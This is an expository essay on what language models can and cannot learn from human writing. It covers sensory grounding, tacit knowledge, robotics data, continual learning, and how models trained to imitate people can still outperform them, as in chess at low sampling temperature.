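This arrangement has the two nested loops that Byrnes describes, in which a slow process shapes a fast learner. The network could learn new artificial languages from a handful of examples, about as well as a statistical model that applied the assumptions directly, and it took minutes at most, while that model could take days. A network with random starting weights needed many more examples.

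The saving was much smaller on English. McCoy and Griffiths trained the network on several million words of speech from conversations with children, and the prior improved its predictions only slightly. The advantage was greater with less text, as expected, because enough data can teach a network what the prior would have provided. In Lee's study, training networks on grid patterns before English saved about a third of the text. Neither result comes near a factor of 100,000. However, both studies measured how well a network predicts text in general, and a prior might help more with the rare constructions on which BabyLM models fail.

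### Models as cultural technologies

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, thinks it is a mistake to compare a language model with a child. She regards language models as a cultural technology, like writing, print or libraries. Such technologies pass on what people have found out and can change a society profoundly, but in her view they are not the kind of thing that can be more or less intelligent than a child. In 2025 she developed this view in *Science* with the political scientist Henry Farrell, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. They also compared large models with markets and bureaucracies, which condense what millions of people know into forms that others can use, such as prices and census tables.

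Besides learning what others know, children investigate for themselves. They drop things, take them apart and ask why, and they revise their ideas when the result surprises them. Gopnik distinguishes transmission, which aims to reproduce what people say, from truth-seeking, which checks it against the world. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that an algorithm trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped give rise to quantum physics, could not have predicted its result. The physicists of the time could not have predicted it either, and knew it only after somebody did the experiment. The example therefore counts against learning without experiments, whether by machines or people, and not against text in particular.

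Sutton emphasizes the child's own activity even more. In his interview with Patel, he denied that infants learn by imitation at all. When Patel suggested that babies try to reproduce their mother's sounds, Sutton replied that a baby may want to make the same sound, but no one can show it which muscles to move, and it has no example to follow when it learns to move its eyes. He regards school as an exception that theories of learning should ignore, since squirrels learn all about the world without it.

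His point about muscles is good, but it applies to how a child carries out an action rather than how the child chooses one. The toddlers who did no better than apes at most puzzles were far better than apes at learning from another person. Gopnik's position fits this evidence more easily, because she holds that children both imitate and discover, and that language models only imitate.

### Testing discovery

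Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik tested this claim in 2023. In one experiment, they asked people and language models how to draw a circle without a compass. The choices were a ruler (which people associate with compasses), a teapot (which has a round base to trace) and a stove (which would not help). Children aged three to seven chose objects like the teapot about 85 per cent of the time, adults about 95 per cent, and the language models from about 8 to 75 per cent. The models did much better when asked which object goes with a compass, scoring about 59 to 83 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for the children.

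On the tool task, the best model, GPT-4, came within about ten points of the children, and the models differed from one another by far more than that. These results are hard to reconcile with a fixed inability to innovate. If combining familiar facts to solve an unfamiliar problem counts as innovation in a child, it should also count in a model. One could object that GPT-4 was only passing on what it had read, that teapots are round and that people trace round things, but the children also knew about teapots beforehand.

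The test of causal discovery is closer to Gopnik's main point. Children played with a virtual machine that lit up when they put the right objects on it. In some versions one right object was enough, and in others it took two together. Four-year-olds experimented without being told how and worked out the rule. Language models that received a written record of such experiments had trouble stating the correct rule. The comparison was uneven because only the children could choose what to try next.

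In 2025, Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues removed this handicap with a text version that let the model choose which objects to put on the machine. The models usually found the rule when one object was enough to activate the machine, but did much worse when it took two. Adults have the same bias. In 2014, Christopher Lucas, Gopnik and others found that four- and five-year-olds learn the two-object rule more readily than adults do. The models may therefore have picked up the bias from text written by adults. It shrank considerably when GX-Chen and colleagues had the models list possible rules and choose experiments that would eliminate some of them.

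Yiu, Gopnik and colleagues also designed a newer picture-based test. A participant sees an object change, for example by rotating or doubling in number, and has to apply the same change to a different object. OpenAI's o1, the strongest model they tested, could usually identify the kind of change, but it often failed to determine the size of the change or apply it to the new object. Children as young as three did better. The failures were worst for rotation, reflection and number, and colour was easier, so weak vision may explain part of the result.

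These models are all more than a year old, so their exact scores are a poor guide to current systems. The improvement in GX-Chen's experiment is more informative because it came without new training. The models could already use evidence to reject a hypothesis, but they seldom did so until the researchers gave them a procedure, whereas the four-year-olds experimented without being told to.

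## What human writing does not contain

Writing leaves out many sensations and movements because words describe them only roughly. A baker can learn from a recipe to knead dough until it springs back, but has to press the dough to learn how springy it feels. Writing also leaves out things that people could have recorded but didn't, such as failed experiments and the false starts behind a finished proof. Even a complete record would end at the date of training, and a model with fixed weights would still have no lasting way to learn from its own work after that.

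### Word meanings tied to the senses

Psychologists study how people connect words with the senses and the body by asking them to rate, for example, how much they experience "flower" by smelling or by using their legs. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked four language models such questions about 4,442 words and compared the answers with existing ratings from more than 4,000 people. The models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked instead how much people experience each word in these ways.

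They then checked whether each model agreed with individual people as well as people agree with one another. On ratings that don't ask about a particular sense, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, they found no shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons. For the senses the figure was 4 of 24, and for movements of parts of the body it was 2 of 20. GPT-4 accounted for all six of those successes. The published study and an earlier version, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, give these correlations with average human ratings, where 1 would mean that a model ranked the words exactly as people do:

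| Rating | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| How easy the thing is to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experience through sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Experience through moving a foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

One explanation Xu and colleagues offer for the weak results on movement is that people seldom describe it. Someone writing about a walk will mention the view and the weather, but not how their calf muscles moved.

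An older result seems to contradict all this. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked GPT models how similar two sensations are. The prompt gave colours only as codes, such as #FF0000 for red. The best correlations with people's judgments were 0.92 for musical pitch and 0.89 for both colour and loudness. The correlation between two groups of people was only 0.90 for pitch, so no model could be expected to do much better. The models also rated notes an octave apart as especially similar, as Western listeners do. When the researchers arranged colours so that the ones GPT-4 rated as similar lay close together, they got the colour wheel.

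Both findings can be true because the tasks call for different knowledge. Marjieh's models compared sensations within one sense, and people have written a great deal about how colours and notes relate to each other. Part of the answer was also in the codes, since even someone who had never heard a sound could tell that a tone of 71 decibels is closer to one of 72 than to one of 74. The models did worse when they had little more than names, with correlations of 0.54 for tastes and 0.42 for the sounds of instruments. Xu's models had to rate how strongly thousands of ordinary words relate to the torso, which hardly anyone has had a reason to write down.

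Some of the shortfall may also come from how the models use the scale. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that further training on some of the human ratings made models noticeably better at the task. Marjieh's prompts contained three examples of human ratings, which may have had a similar effect. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on Xu's study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how much sensory experience language already contains and whether the two can be cleanly separated.

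Xu and colleagues think much of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 comes from its training on images as well as text. GPT-4 gained most on the ratings most closely related to sight. How closely a rating was related to sight accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's gains, compared with 26 per cent for a similar pair of Google models.

I would expect a difference like this if pictures helped, but other evidence makes it look less convincing.

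Better training on text could explain most of GPT-4's improvement over earlier models. Marjieh and colleagues found that its advantage was no larger for colour than for pitch or taste. Xu's team reports that DeepSeek-V3, which was trained only on text, did about as well as GPT-4. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), GPT-4 gave more human-like ratings than GPT-4o, a later model that OpenAI trained on text, images and sound together.

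Newer models give answers closer to people's when the question is direct. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, by having them rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as colour, taste and emotion. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with human ratings, compared with about 0.89 between groups of people.

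The researchers also asked models what came to mind for abstract nouns such as "justice", and sorted the answers into categories. The best model reached only 0.37, compared with 0.97 for people. The models' answers contained far more word associations than people's did, and far fewer feelings. Larger models were better at the ratings but not at this task. The human answers came from a German study and the models worked with English translations, but a second experiment with other words gave similar results, 0.33 against 0.91. Training as chat assistants may encourage dictionary-like answers, so the text may not be the only cause. The models have evidently learned a good deal about how concepts relate to feelings and the senses, but they seldom use it unprompted.

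### Physical skill and Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make a computer play draughts like an adult, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that people see and move without effort or awareness because evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to refine these abilities, whereas they find abstract reasoning difficult because it is recent.

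The same history leaves gaps in the written record, because people mostly write about what they have to think about. There are many books about chess, but few descriptions of how tightly to grip a wet glass. The Gradient adds that some tasks can't be turned into symbols at all. Sweeping a floor is one example, unlike the board game Othello, which two people can play with pen and paper.

Robot developers can't download the missing material, so they have to make it. Physical Intelligence, a company that Levine co-founded, gets much of its data from people who operate robots by remote control. In 2025 Levine told Patel, in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, that the company had 10 to 100 times less data than developers use to train models on text and images. He called the comparison rough because one moment of a robot's day is nearly identical to the next. In November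 2025 another company, Generalist AI, reported having 270,000 hours of recordings of objects being handled. That is about 31 years of continuous work, compared with about 475,000 years to type out Llama 3's training text.

Language pretraining makes up for part of this shortage. Physical Intelligence builds its robot models on Gemma, which Google has released for anyone to use. An added component converts camera images into a form the model can process. Given the instruction "clean up the kitchen", the model can first write out steps, such as picking up the sponge. Another component, the action expert, then produces the motor commands without using tokens, because fine movements have to be smooth, fast and precise.

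The pretrained model brings knowledge of what objects are, roughly where they are in a picture and what is likely to happen to them. For example, Levine says a current model that sees a slippery-floor sign can guess what will happen to someone who walks across the floor, which no self-driving car could do in 2009. People can also teach a robot through language. Levine's team found that once a robot was fairly competent, they could improve it by standing beside it and telling it to put the cup in the sink, without steering its arms.

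Pretraining doesn't supply the movements, though developers may need less data on a particular task than one would think. Physical Intelligence trained π0.5, a model from April 2025, using about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing housework. In the first stage of training, 97.6 per cent of the examples came from other sources, including other kinds of robot and the web. A robot running the model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in, though not reliably.

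The robots also combine what they have learned in ways nobody planned. One accidentally picked up two T-shirts, and when the second got in the way of folding the first, it threw the second back in the bin. The robot had only about a second of memory. Levine sees this as another example of Moravec's paradox, since a well-practised physical skill needs little memory, while the mental work people find hard needs a lot.

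His median estimate for when robots will be able to run a household on their own is about 2030. He has a commercial interest in that forecast, and he also says that nobody knows how much data it will take. The robots he has in mind would collect much of that data while working. In November 2025 his company reported that a model had more than doubled its rate of work on some of the hardest tasks after training on its own attempts and on human corrections, practice that reading could not have replaced.

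### Knowledge that people don't write down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge in 1966 with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who begins to tip to one side steers into the fall, and the resulting turn holds the bicycle up. For a lean of angle θ at speed *v*, the turn must have a radius of

r = v² ÷ (g × tan θ)

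where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 4 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees, this comes to about 19 metres. A language model can explain the formula and do the sum. Most cyclists can do neither, and knowing the formula wouldn't keep a beginner upright.

Science depends on tacit knowledge too. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded using published papers alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. The scientists who wrote the papers often didn't know which details of their own apparatus mattered, so any omissions weren't necessarily deliberate.

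Other knowledge goes unrecorded because nobody has a reason to publish it. In 2014 Annie Franco and colleagues traced 221 social-science experiments from one American programme. Experiments with strong results were 60 percentage points more likely to be written up than those that found no effect, and 40 points more likely to be published. A model that learns from the published record will therefore tend to overestimate how often ideas work.

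Failures can be valuable as training data. In 2016 Paul Raccuglia and colleagues trained a program on old laboratory notebooks that included many failed attempts to grow crystals. Its suggestions for making new compounds worked 89 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for the chemists' own. The study doesn't show how much of that advantage came from the failures, but without them the program would have had little evidence of what to avoid.

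Finished documents also omit most of the thinking behind them. A published proof gives the steps that worked, in an order the author may have settled on only at the end. In 2025 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues tried to recover this missing thinking by having a language model write out the thoughts that might lie behind passages of mathematical text. A small model trained on the expanded text solved 25.4 per cent of problems on a standard mathematics test, compared with 5.7 per cent for one trained on the same amount of the original text. Some of the improvement may have come from knowledge added by the model that wrote the thoughts, which was stronger than the one being trained. The result still suggests that leaving out these steps makes text harder to learn from, and that a good enough model can reconstruct some of them.

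Polanyi's point has a limit, because people who can't state what they know still act on it, and a record of their actions can reveal it. Few English speakers could explain why "a big red ball" sounds right and "a red big ball" sounds wrong, but they follow the rule when they write, and a model learns it from their text. In OpenAI's Minecraft experiment, an agent trained on players' key presses learned skills that the players had never described.

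In 2023 Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents, some of whom had an AI assistant trained on past conversations. The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14 per cent on average and by 34 per cent for new and less skilled agents, but made little difference for the most experienced. The researchers suggest that the assistant had learned the best agents' habits and passed them on, although nobody had written those habits down as rules.

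Customer support by chat suits learning from human writing because the transcript contains both the customer's problem and the agent's response. But a nurse's note that a patient "looks unwell" records a judgment and leaves out the skin colour and breathing that prompted it. A model trained on many such notes could learn what nurses do when a patient looks unwell without learning to recognise such a patient.

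### What images, video and actions add

A camera could have recorded the patient's skin colour. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and New York University, tested what visual data adds by training models on text and visual material together from the start. Most earlier projects had added vision to an already trained language model, which makes it hard to tell what the pictures contributed. The main comparison used 520 billion tokens of text, either alone or with 520 billion tokens of visual data.

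Adding video to the training data barely harmed the model's command of language. The model trained with video predicted new web text slightly better than the text-only model, but predicted a less familiar collection of notes slightly worse. Captioned images did a little more harm, probably because captions differ from ordinary prose. Adding text had a clearer benefit, consistently improving the pictures a model generated. Predicting text is a poor test of physical understanding, though, because the test passages leave out much the same things as the training passages.

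Video was more useful for predicting the effects of movement. The researchers gave a model four frames from a robot's camera and a movement described in text, and it had to generate the view that would follow. Training on 50 billion tokens of navigation data and 50 billion of general video worked better than training on 100 billion tokens of navigation data alone. In another test, with 200 billion tokens in total, raising the share of navigation data above 1 per cent hardly improved performance. These results are encouraging for robotics, where recordings of actions are scarce. But a model can learn from video how a scene will look from two steps to the left much more easily than it can learn how hard to squeeze a tomato.

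Vision also needs a great deal of data. According to The Decoder's *LLM text data is drying up, but Meta points to unlabeled video*, the study found that the best amount of data grows with computation *C* as C^0.53 for language and C^0.63 for vision. Computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights *N* times the amount of data, so the best number of weights grows as C^0.47 and C^0.37. The data needed for a given number of weights then grows as

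language: N^(0.53 ÷ 0.47) ≈ N^1.13

vision: N^(0.63 ÷ 0.37) ≈ N^1.70

Going from 1 billion to 100 billion weights therefore increases the amount of data vision needs, relative to language, by a factor of 100^0.57, or about 14. At a trillion weights, the study's estimate is 51. These are long extrapolations, since the study's standard models used only about 1.5 billion weights per token. A design that sends each token through a small part of a larger network halved the imbalance.

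The Gradient objects to this approach, arguing that separately trained components for sight, language and action make a patchwork, and that these abilities should develop together in a system that interacts with the world. The objection partly applies here, because the component that processed images had already learned from captioned pictures, and so from human language. When Tong and colleagues used raw pixels instead, the model generated worse images but was nearly as good at answering questions about pictures. The pretrained component may therefore become unnecessary with more training.

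Levine worries instead that a passive viewer of video doesn't know what to look for. He told Patel to imagine someone who watches recordings of sport for a year and only then hears that they will have to play tennis. They would have learned far more if they had known beforehand. For the same reason, he expects a model that already controls a robot to learn more from video. Video also leaves some information out. A film of a master baker shows when she stops kneading, but not the feel of the dough that made her stop. Recording that would take sensors on her hands, and no such recordings exist on the scale of the internet.

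### Learning on the job

Adding more kinds of training data doesn't help a model retain information from yesterday's use. An employee who makes a mistake on Monday can usually avoid it on Tuesday, but a language model with fixed weights can do so only if software adds Monday's lesson to its input. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, which is learning during use that makes lasting changes to the system.

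Developers could keep adjusting the weights, but training on new material tends to damage old knowledge, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then retested it on general-knowledge questions. After ordinary training of all its weights, its score on those questions fell by 89 per cent. The researchers then tried a network with a large bank of memory slots and changed only the slots most specific to the new facts. This model learned the facts equally well, and its general-knowledge score fell by only 11 per cent. Even so, a loss of that size with every batch of new facts would soon add up.

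Most current systems rely instead on the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. A person speaking without a break produces about 200 tokens a minute, or 96,000 in an eight-hour day, so a window of a million tokens would hold about ten working days of talk. It would also need a lot of working memory. At 320 kilobytes per token, the figure for Llama 3, a million tokens would fill 320 gigabytes, more than twice the space the model's weights take up. Newer designs need less. Software can also let a model write notes to itself and search them later, but the notes have the same weaknesses as other writing. It is much easier to write down a customer's name than a knack for dealing with that customer.

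Within a single task, these substitutes can work very well. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and the score depends partly on how many actions the player needs compared with people. People can solve all the games. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (revised April 2026) reports that the best of the leading models scored 0.5 per cent when the test was released in March. *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), also from the foundation, reports a score of 30.16 per cent for Anthropic's model of that name.

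*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports two scores for OpenAI's newest flagship, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. The scores come from different harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and carries out its moves. The lower score comes from the foundation's Standard harness, which doesn't depend on the company and gives the fairest comparison between models. The higher score comes from a harness with features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. Better handling of what the model had already seen therefore raised the score by 37 points. A system with fixed weights can evidently learn its way around a small, unfamiliar world, as long as it keeps good track of what it has found out.

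The household robot Levine hopes for would work for six months or a year from one set of instructions, such as making dinner at six and doing laundry on Saturdays. In June it would have to remember that the family disliked a dish in March, and a written note could store that. It should also fold shirts faster by then, which would probably require changing its weights.

Companies get experience into a model's weights by retraining it. Levine described this to Patel as a loop in which developers study how a model behaves in use and then adjust it. The loop can be quick where feedback is plentiful. In September 2025 Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported that it was updating its autocomplete model several times a day, rewarding it whenever programmers accepted a suggestion. The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher.

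Few jobs give such clear feedback. Levine points out that a badly folded T-shirt is obvious, but someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never find out. Cursor's model also learned what programmers in general accept. A model that learned one office's habits would need at least some weights of its own, and someone would have to check that each update hadn't made it worse at other tasks.

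## How a model that predicts people can outperform them

A model with cameras, touch sensors and a lasting memory would still learn mostly by predicting what people write and do. The imitation ceiling is the supposed limit that a model that learns this way can at best equal the people it predicts.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turn this intuition into a short proof. Suppose that *k* people answer the same questions, and that person *i* gives answer *y* to question *x* with probability fᵢ(y|x). Training lowers the loss until the model's probabilities match the average of theirs:

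f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x)

Taking an answer from this model is like picking one of the *k* people at random and taking that person's answer. If R is the average score, then

R(f̄) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ)

because an average can't exceed the largest number that goes into it. A perfect model of ten chess players would therefore play like one of the ten chosen afresh at each move. A bigger network or more games by the same players would only bring it closer to that.

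The proof assumes that everyone is equally likely to answer every question, that every test question could have appeared in training, and that the model gives each answer exactly as often as it predicts people would. None of these assumptions holds for ordinary text and ordinary use.

### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

The proof limits how well the model's answers score, not how much the model may have to know to predict. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point in 2023 with the example of a web page that lists numbers and their prime factors. To produce a line such as "8,051 = 83 × 97", the writer only had to pick two primes and multiply them, but a model that reads from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it. If it can't, and spreads its probability evenly over the 24 primes small enough to be the smaller factor, its loss on that factor is log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits,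 compared with zero for a model that can factor.

Much ordinary text is harder to predict than to write. Researchers write down what happened in their experiment, but a model has to predict it. Yudkowsky distinguished between making mistakes and predicting them. A model can predict a writer's mistakes without being prone to them, just as an actor who plays a fool needn't be one.

So the training task itself doesn't limit a model to human ability, but training may not solve every hard task. The invoice total in the earlier example was learnable because every partial method of multiplying lowered the loss. Factoring has few such partial methods, and nobody knows a practical way to factor the product of two 300-digit primes on an ordinary computer. A model's loss stays high on a line of text that gives such a product and then its factors, but these lines are so rare that they hardly affect its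 average loss.

We also can't infer much about a learner from the difficulty of a task it does imperfectly. For example, a player of rock, paper, scissors might see the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with a strong code. Perfect play would require breaking the code, but a player who ignores the message and moves at random would still win a third of the games.

A model that can outperform people may not do so. If it can predict both grandmasters and beginners, it will continue a beginner's game with a beginner's moves. Sometimes a user can get better moves by using the format of the text. If game records gave the result before the moves, a user could begin the prompt by stating that White won, and the most likely continuation would contain good moves for White, though still the sort that human winners make.

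### Four standards for "superhuman"

Whether imitating people can make a model "superhuman" depends on the standard. The economist Tom Cunningham's *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) defines four standards, each of which compares the model's average squared error with people's. Suppose that two jars hold 100 beans each. Anna guesses 100 for the first and 80 for the second, so her average squared error is (0 + 400) ÷ 2 = 200. Ben guesses 130 and 110, so his is (900 + 100) ÷ 2 = 500.

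| Standard | The model's error must be no larger than | With the jars |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | The average of people's errors | 350 |
| Medium | The error of people's averaged guesses | 125 |
| Strong | The error of the best person | 200 |
| Super-strong | The error of whoever does best on each question | 50 |

Here the medium standard is harder to meet than the strong one, but with different guesses it could be easier.

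Cunningham describes five ways in which a model that only imitates people could beat them:

- Noise: the model averages out people's random mistakes.
- Specialization: it answers each question like the people who usually write about that subject.
- Interpolation: it combines what different people know, and so answers questions that none of them could.
- Priors: it starts with better assumptions than people do, and so finds patterns they have missed.
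- Tacit knowledge: it learns from people's judgments what they know but can't state.

He argues that the first two are enough for every standard except the super-strong one, which requires the model to do at least as well on each question as whoever knows most about it. In 2023 he found little evidence that any model had met that standard. This was partly because many tests treat human answers as correct, so they would mark a model wrong whenever it was right and the people weren't.

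### Averaging out mistakes

Software that runs a language model can choose answers at different rates from those the model predicts. It usually has a setting called temperature, τ. The software raises each predicted probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. As τ approaches zero, the software almost always picks the most likely answer.

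Suppose that players find the best move in a position 60 per cent of the time and scatter their mistakes evenly over eight other moves, at 5 per cent each. With τ = 0.5, the program squares these probabilities, and the best move's share becomes

0.6² ÷ (0.6² + 8 × 0.05²) = 0.36 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 95%

With τ close to zero, the model finds the best move every time, although no player does. But suppose instead that 40 per cent of players find the best move and the other 60 per cent all make the same mistake. Lowering the temperature now does harm:

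| Temperature | Best move when mistakes are scattered | Best move when most players share one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 99.96% | 16% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

A low temperature works like a majority vote, which removes scattered mistakes and makes a shared one permanent.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with about a billion chess games from Lichess, a free chess website. They trained networks with 50 million weights to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The networks received no rules, no picture of the board and no reward for winning. One network trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

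At a temperature of 0.001, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score roughly 95 per cent of the points, so the network capped at 1000 was far better than anyone whose games it had learned from. At a temperature of 1, neither network surpassed the players it learned from, as expected from the proof. The network capped at 1500 didn't surpass its players at any temperature.

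By Stockfish's estimates, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the first network's chance of winning from 37.8 to 39.95 per cent, averaged over positions. The change made little difference in most positions, but the improvement came from a few where it added more than five percentage points. This is what one would expect if weak players mostly play reasonable moves but blunder at critical moments, each in a different way.

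Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of diversity. They found that people's moves in positions that had occurred more than 100 times varied less in the data with higher rating caps. On their account, a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player with random mistakes added, but this relationship doesn't hold between 1500 and 2000. The stronger players' errors are more alike, so a vote doesn't remove them.

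That explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three networks. Alternatively, a network this small, playing without a board, may be unable to get much beyond 1500 whatever games it learns from. The first two networks stopped at about the same rating despite their different caps, which fits both explanations equally well. Training a larger network on the same games could help distinguish between them.

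The result shows that a model can outplay the people it learned from. But players rated 1000 often play the best move, so the result doesn't show that the network found any idea those players lacked. Zhang and colleagues themselves warn that removing errors is not evidence of new abstract reasoning.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, repeated the test with facts instead of moves. They invented a world of people, places and occupations and created simulated experts, who each knew a fixed share of the facts and believed random falsehoods in place of the rest. They then trained GPT-2 on the experts' sentences. When each of 100 experts knew only 20 per cent of the facts, the model still answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. It could do so without a majority of experts knowing each fact, because the true answer only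 had to be more common than any single false one.

The simulated experts made their errors independently, whereas people read the same books and repeat each other's mistakes. For example, many people believe that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun. If most pages on the subject contained this claim, a model at a low temperature would output it every time. People who write at length about the seasons tend to know some astronomy, which protects the model from this error.

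### Combining what different people know

Two specialists are enough to show how this protection works. Suppose that a lawyer answers 90 per cent of legal questions correctly and 30 per cent of chemical ones, while a chemist does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60 per cent. A model that learns from their writing, used at a temperature of 1, scores differently depending on who wrote about what:

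| Who wrote the answers in each field | Model's score |
|---|---|
| The specialist in that field wrote 90% | 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84% |
| Each wrote half | 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60% |
| The specialist in that field wrote 10% | 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 30% = 36% |

In the first row the model beats both people without any majority vote, because the assumption that everyone is equally likely to answer every question no longer holds. For two experts *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model can do this only if

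E[(r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b)] > 0

Here r_a is expert *a*'s expected score on a question, g_a is the probability that an answer to that question in the training data came from *a*, and E is the average over test questions. In words, the experts who are better at a question must also tend to be the ones who write about it.

Their experiment confirmed this on a larger scale. They divided the facts of their fictional world into 5,000 fields and gave each simulated expert special knowledge of some fields. Even when every expert knew only 1 per cent of the facts overall, a model that learned from enough experts became nearly perfect. The model did better when the experts kept more closely to their own fields.

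Cunningham thinks language models work as well as they do only because people tend to write about what they know. On subjects where the most talkative people are the least accurate, as he suggests may happen with conspiracy theories, a model that imitates the typical writer will do worse than the average person. His formal model also shows that when people record only part of what they have observed, a model that imitates them will on average do worse than they do on the rest. This applies to a model that has only read about kneading dough.

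Specialization lets a model match the best person on each question, but to go further it has to combine what different people know. In Cunningham's model each feature of a question adds a fixed amount to the answer. To put this in terms of bread, suppose that a recipe normally gives a loaf 12 centimetres high. One baker has found that a cold kitchen makes the loaf 3 centimetres lower, and another has found that old yeast makes it 4 centimetres lower. Neither knows what happens with old yeast in a cold kitchen. A model that has learned from both can work out that the loaf will be

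12 − 3 − 4 = 5 centimetres high

This is right only if the two effects simply add up, and in a real kitchen they might not.

Cunningham's real example is GPT-3, which could answer questions in Catalan even though only 35 million words of its training text, about 0.02 per cent, were in that language. It had presumably learned many of the facts in its answers from English pages. It may well have been able to state facts in Catalan that no Catalan speaker knew, but nobody has checked.

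Abreu and colleagues tested such combinations. In their fictional world, one expert might know where a person was born and another might know who governs that place, so neither could say who governs the person's birthplace. They trained a Llama model with 1 billion weights on the separate facts, along with 80,000 combined facts that a single expert knew. On questions that needed facts from two experts, it scored 34 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a crude guess based on which answers usually went with the second half of the question. The model had learned nearly all of the separate facts, so it had trouble combining them.

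The score rose above 60 per cent when the model wrote down the intermediate fact before answering. Once the model has written down the birthplace, a single expert could answer the remaining question. Written reasoning can therefore make up for much of the network's failure to combine facts internally, but the model still depends on experts having supplied each step.

### Patterns that people have missed

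A model might also learn a pattern from the record that no contributor noticed. Cunningham imagines a model trained on astronomical observations that contain an unknown cycle. If a user asked "Where will Venus be on 16 June?", the model would probably answer as an astronomer of the time would have, mistakes included. But if the user began an observer's log entry with "On 16 June Venus was observed to be", the most likely ending would be Venus's true position. The observers recorded true positions even when their theory was wrong, so a good enough predictor could learn the cycle from the log.

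Simple statistical formulas are an early example of machines outperforming people through better assumptions. Research going back to the 1950s found that they predict some outcomes from a few facts about a patient better than clinicians do. But those formulas were derived from the outcomes themselves. Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model outperforming people through better assumptions.

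A model could also outperform people by drawing on their tacit knowledge, because people can often recognise quality that they can't produce. Most readers can tell a gripping opening sentence from a dull one, but few can write a gripping one. If a model learned to predict such judgments accurately, a program could search through thousands of sentences for the one that readers would like best. Cunningham cites a model that learned from people's ratings of summaries. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70 per cent of the time. This figure may overstate the model's advantage, since the human writers may not have been aiming at what the raters wanted. The model's training also used the ratings as rewards, so the result didn't come from prediction alone.

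Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover what they call skill discovery. To test whether predicting human writing can lead a model to discover something no writer knew, researchers need questions whose answers are known today but were unknown to everyone who wrote the training text.

### Models that stop at a past date

Past discoveries provide such questions. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. A modern model can't take this test because its training text contains the answer many times. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that instructing a current model to behave as if its knowledge ended earlier doesn't reliably remove what it learned about later events.

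Researchers have therefore begun to train models from scratch on old text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a Polish collection from before 1918, lists several families of these models. Some families have a separate cutoff for each recent year and are used to test forecasts without hindsight. The historical models include Ranke-4B, from economic historians in Zurich and Cologne, and TypewriterLM, which Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Language Model from 1913*. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford (2026) describe one of the largest historical models in *Introducing talkie*. The training text for *GPT-1905* stops just before Einstein's first papers on relativity and light.

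| Model | Text ends in | Weights | Tokens of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1905 | 1904 | 3.3 billion | 40 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946, in several versions | 4 billion | 80 billion |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion |

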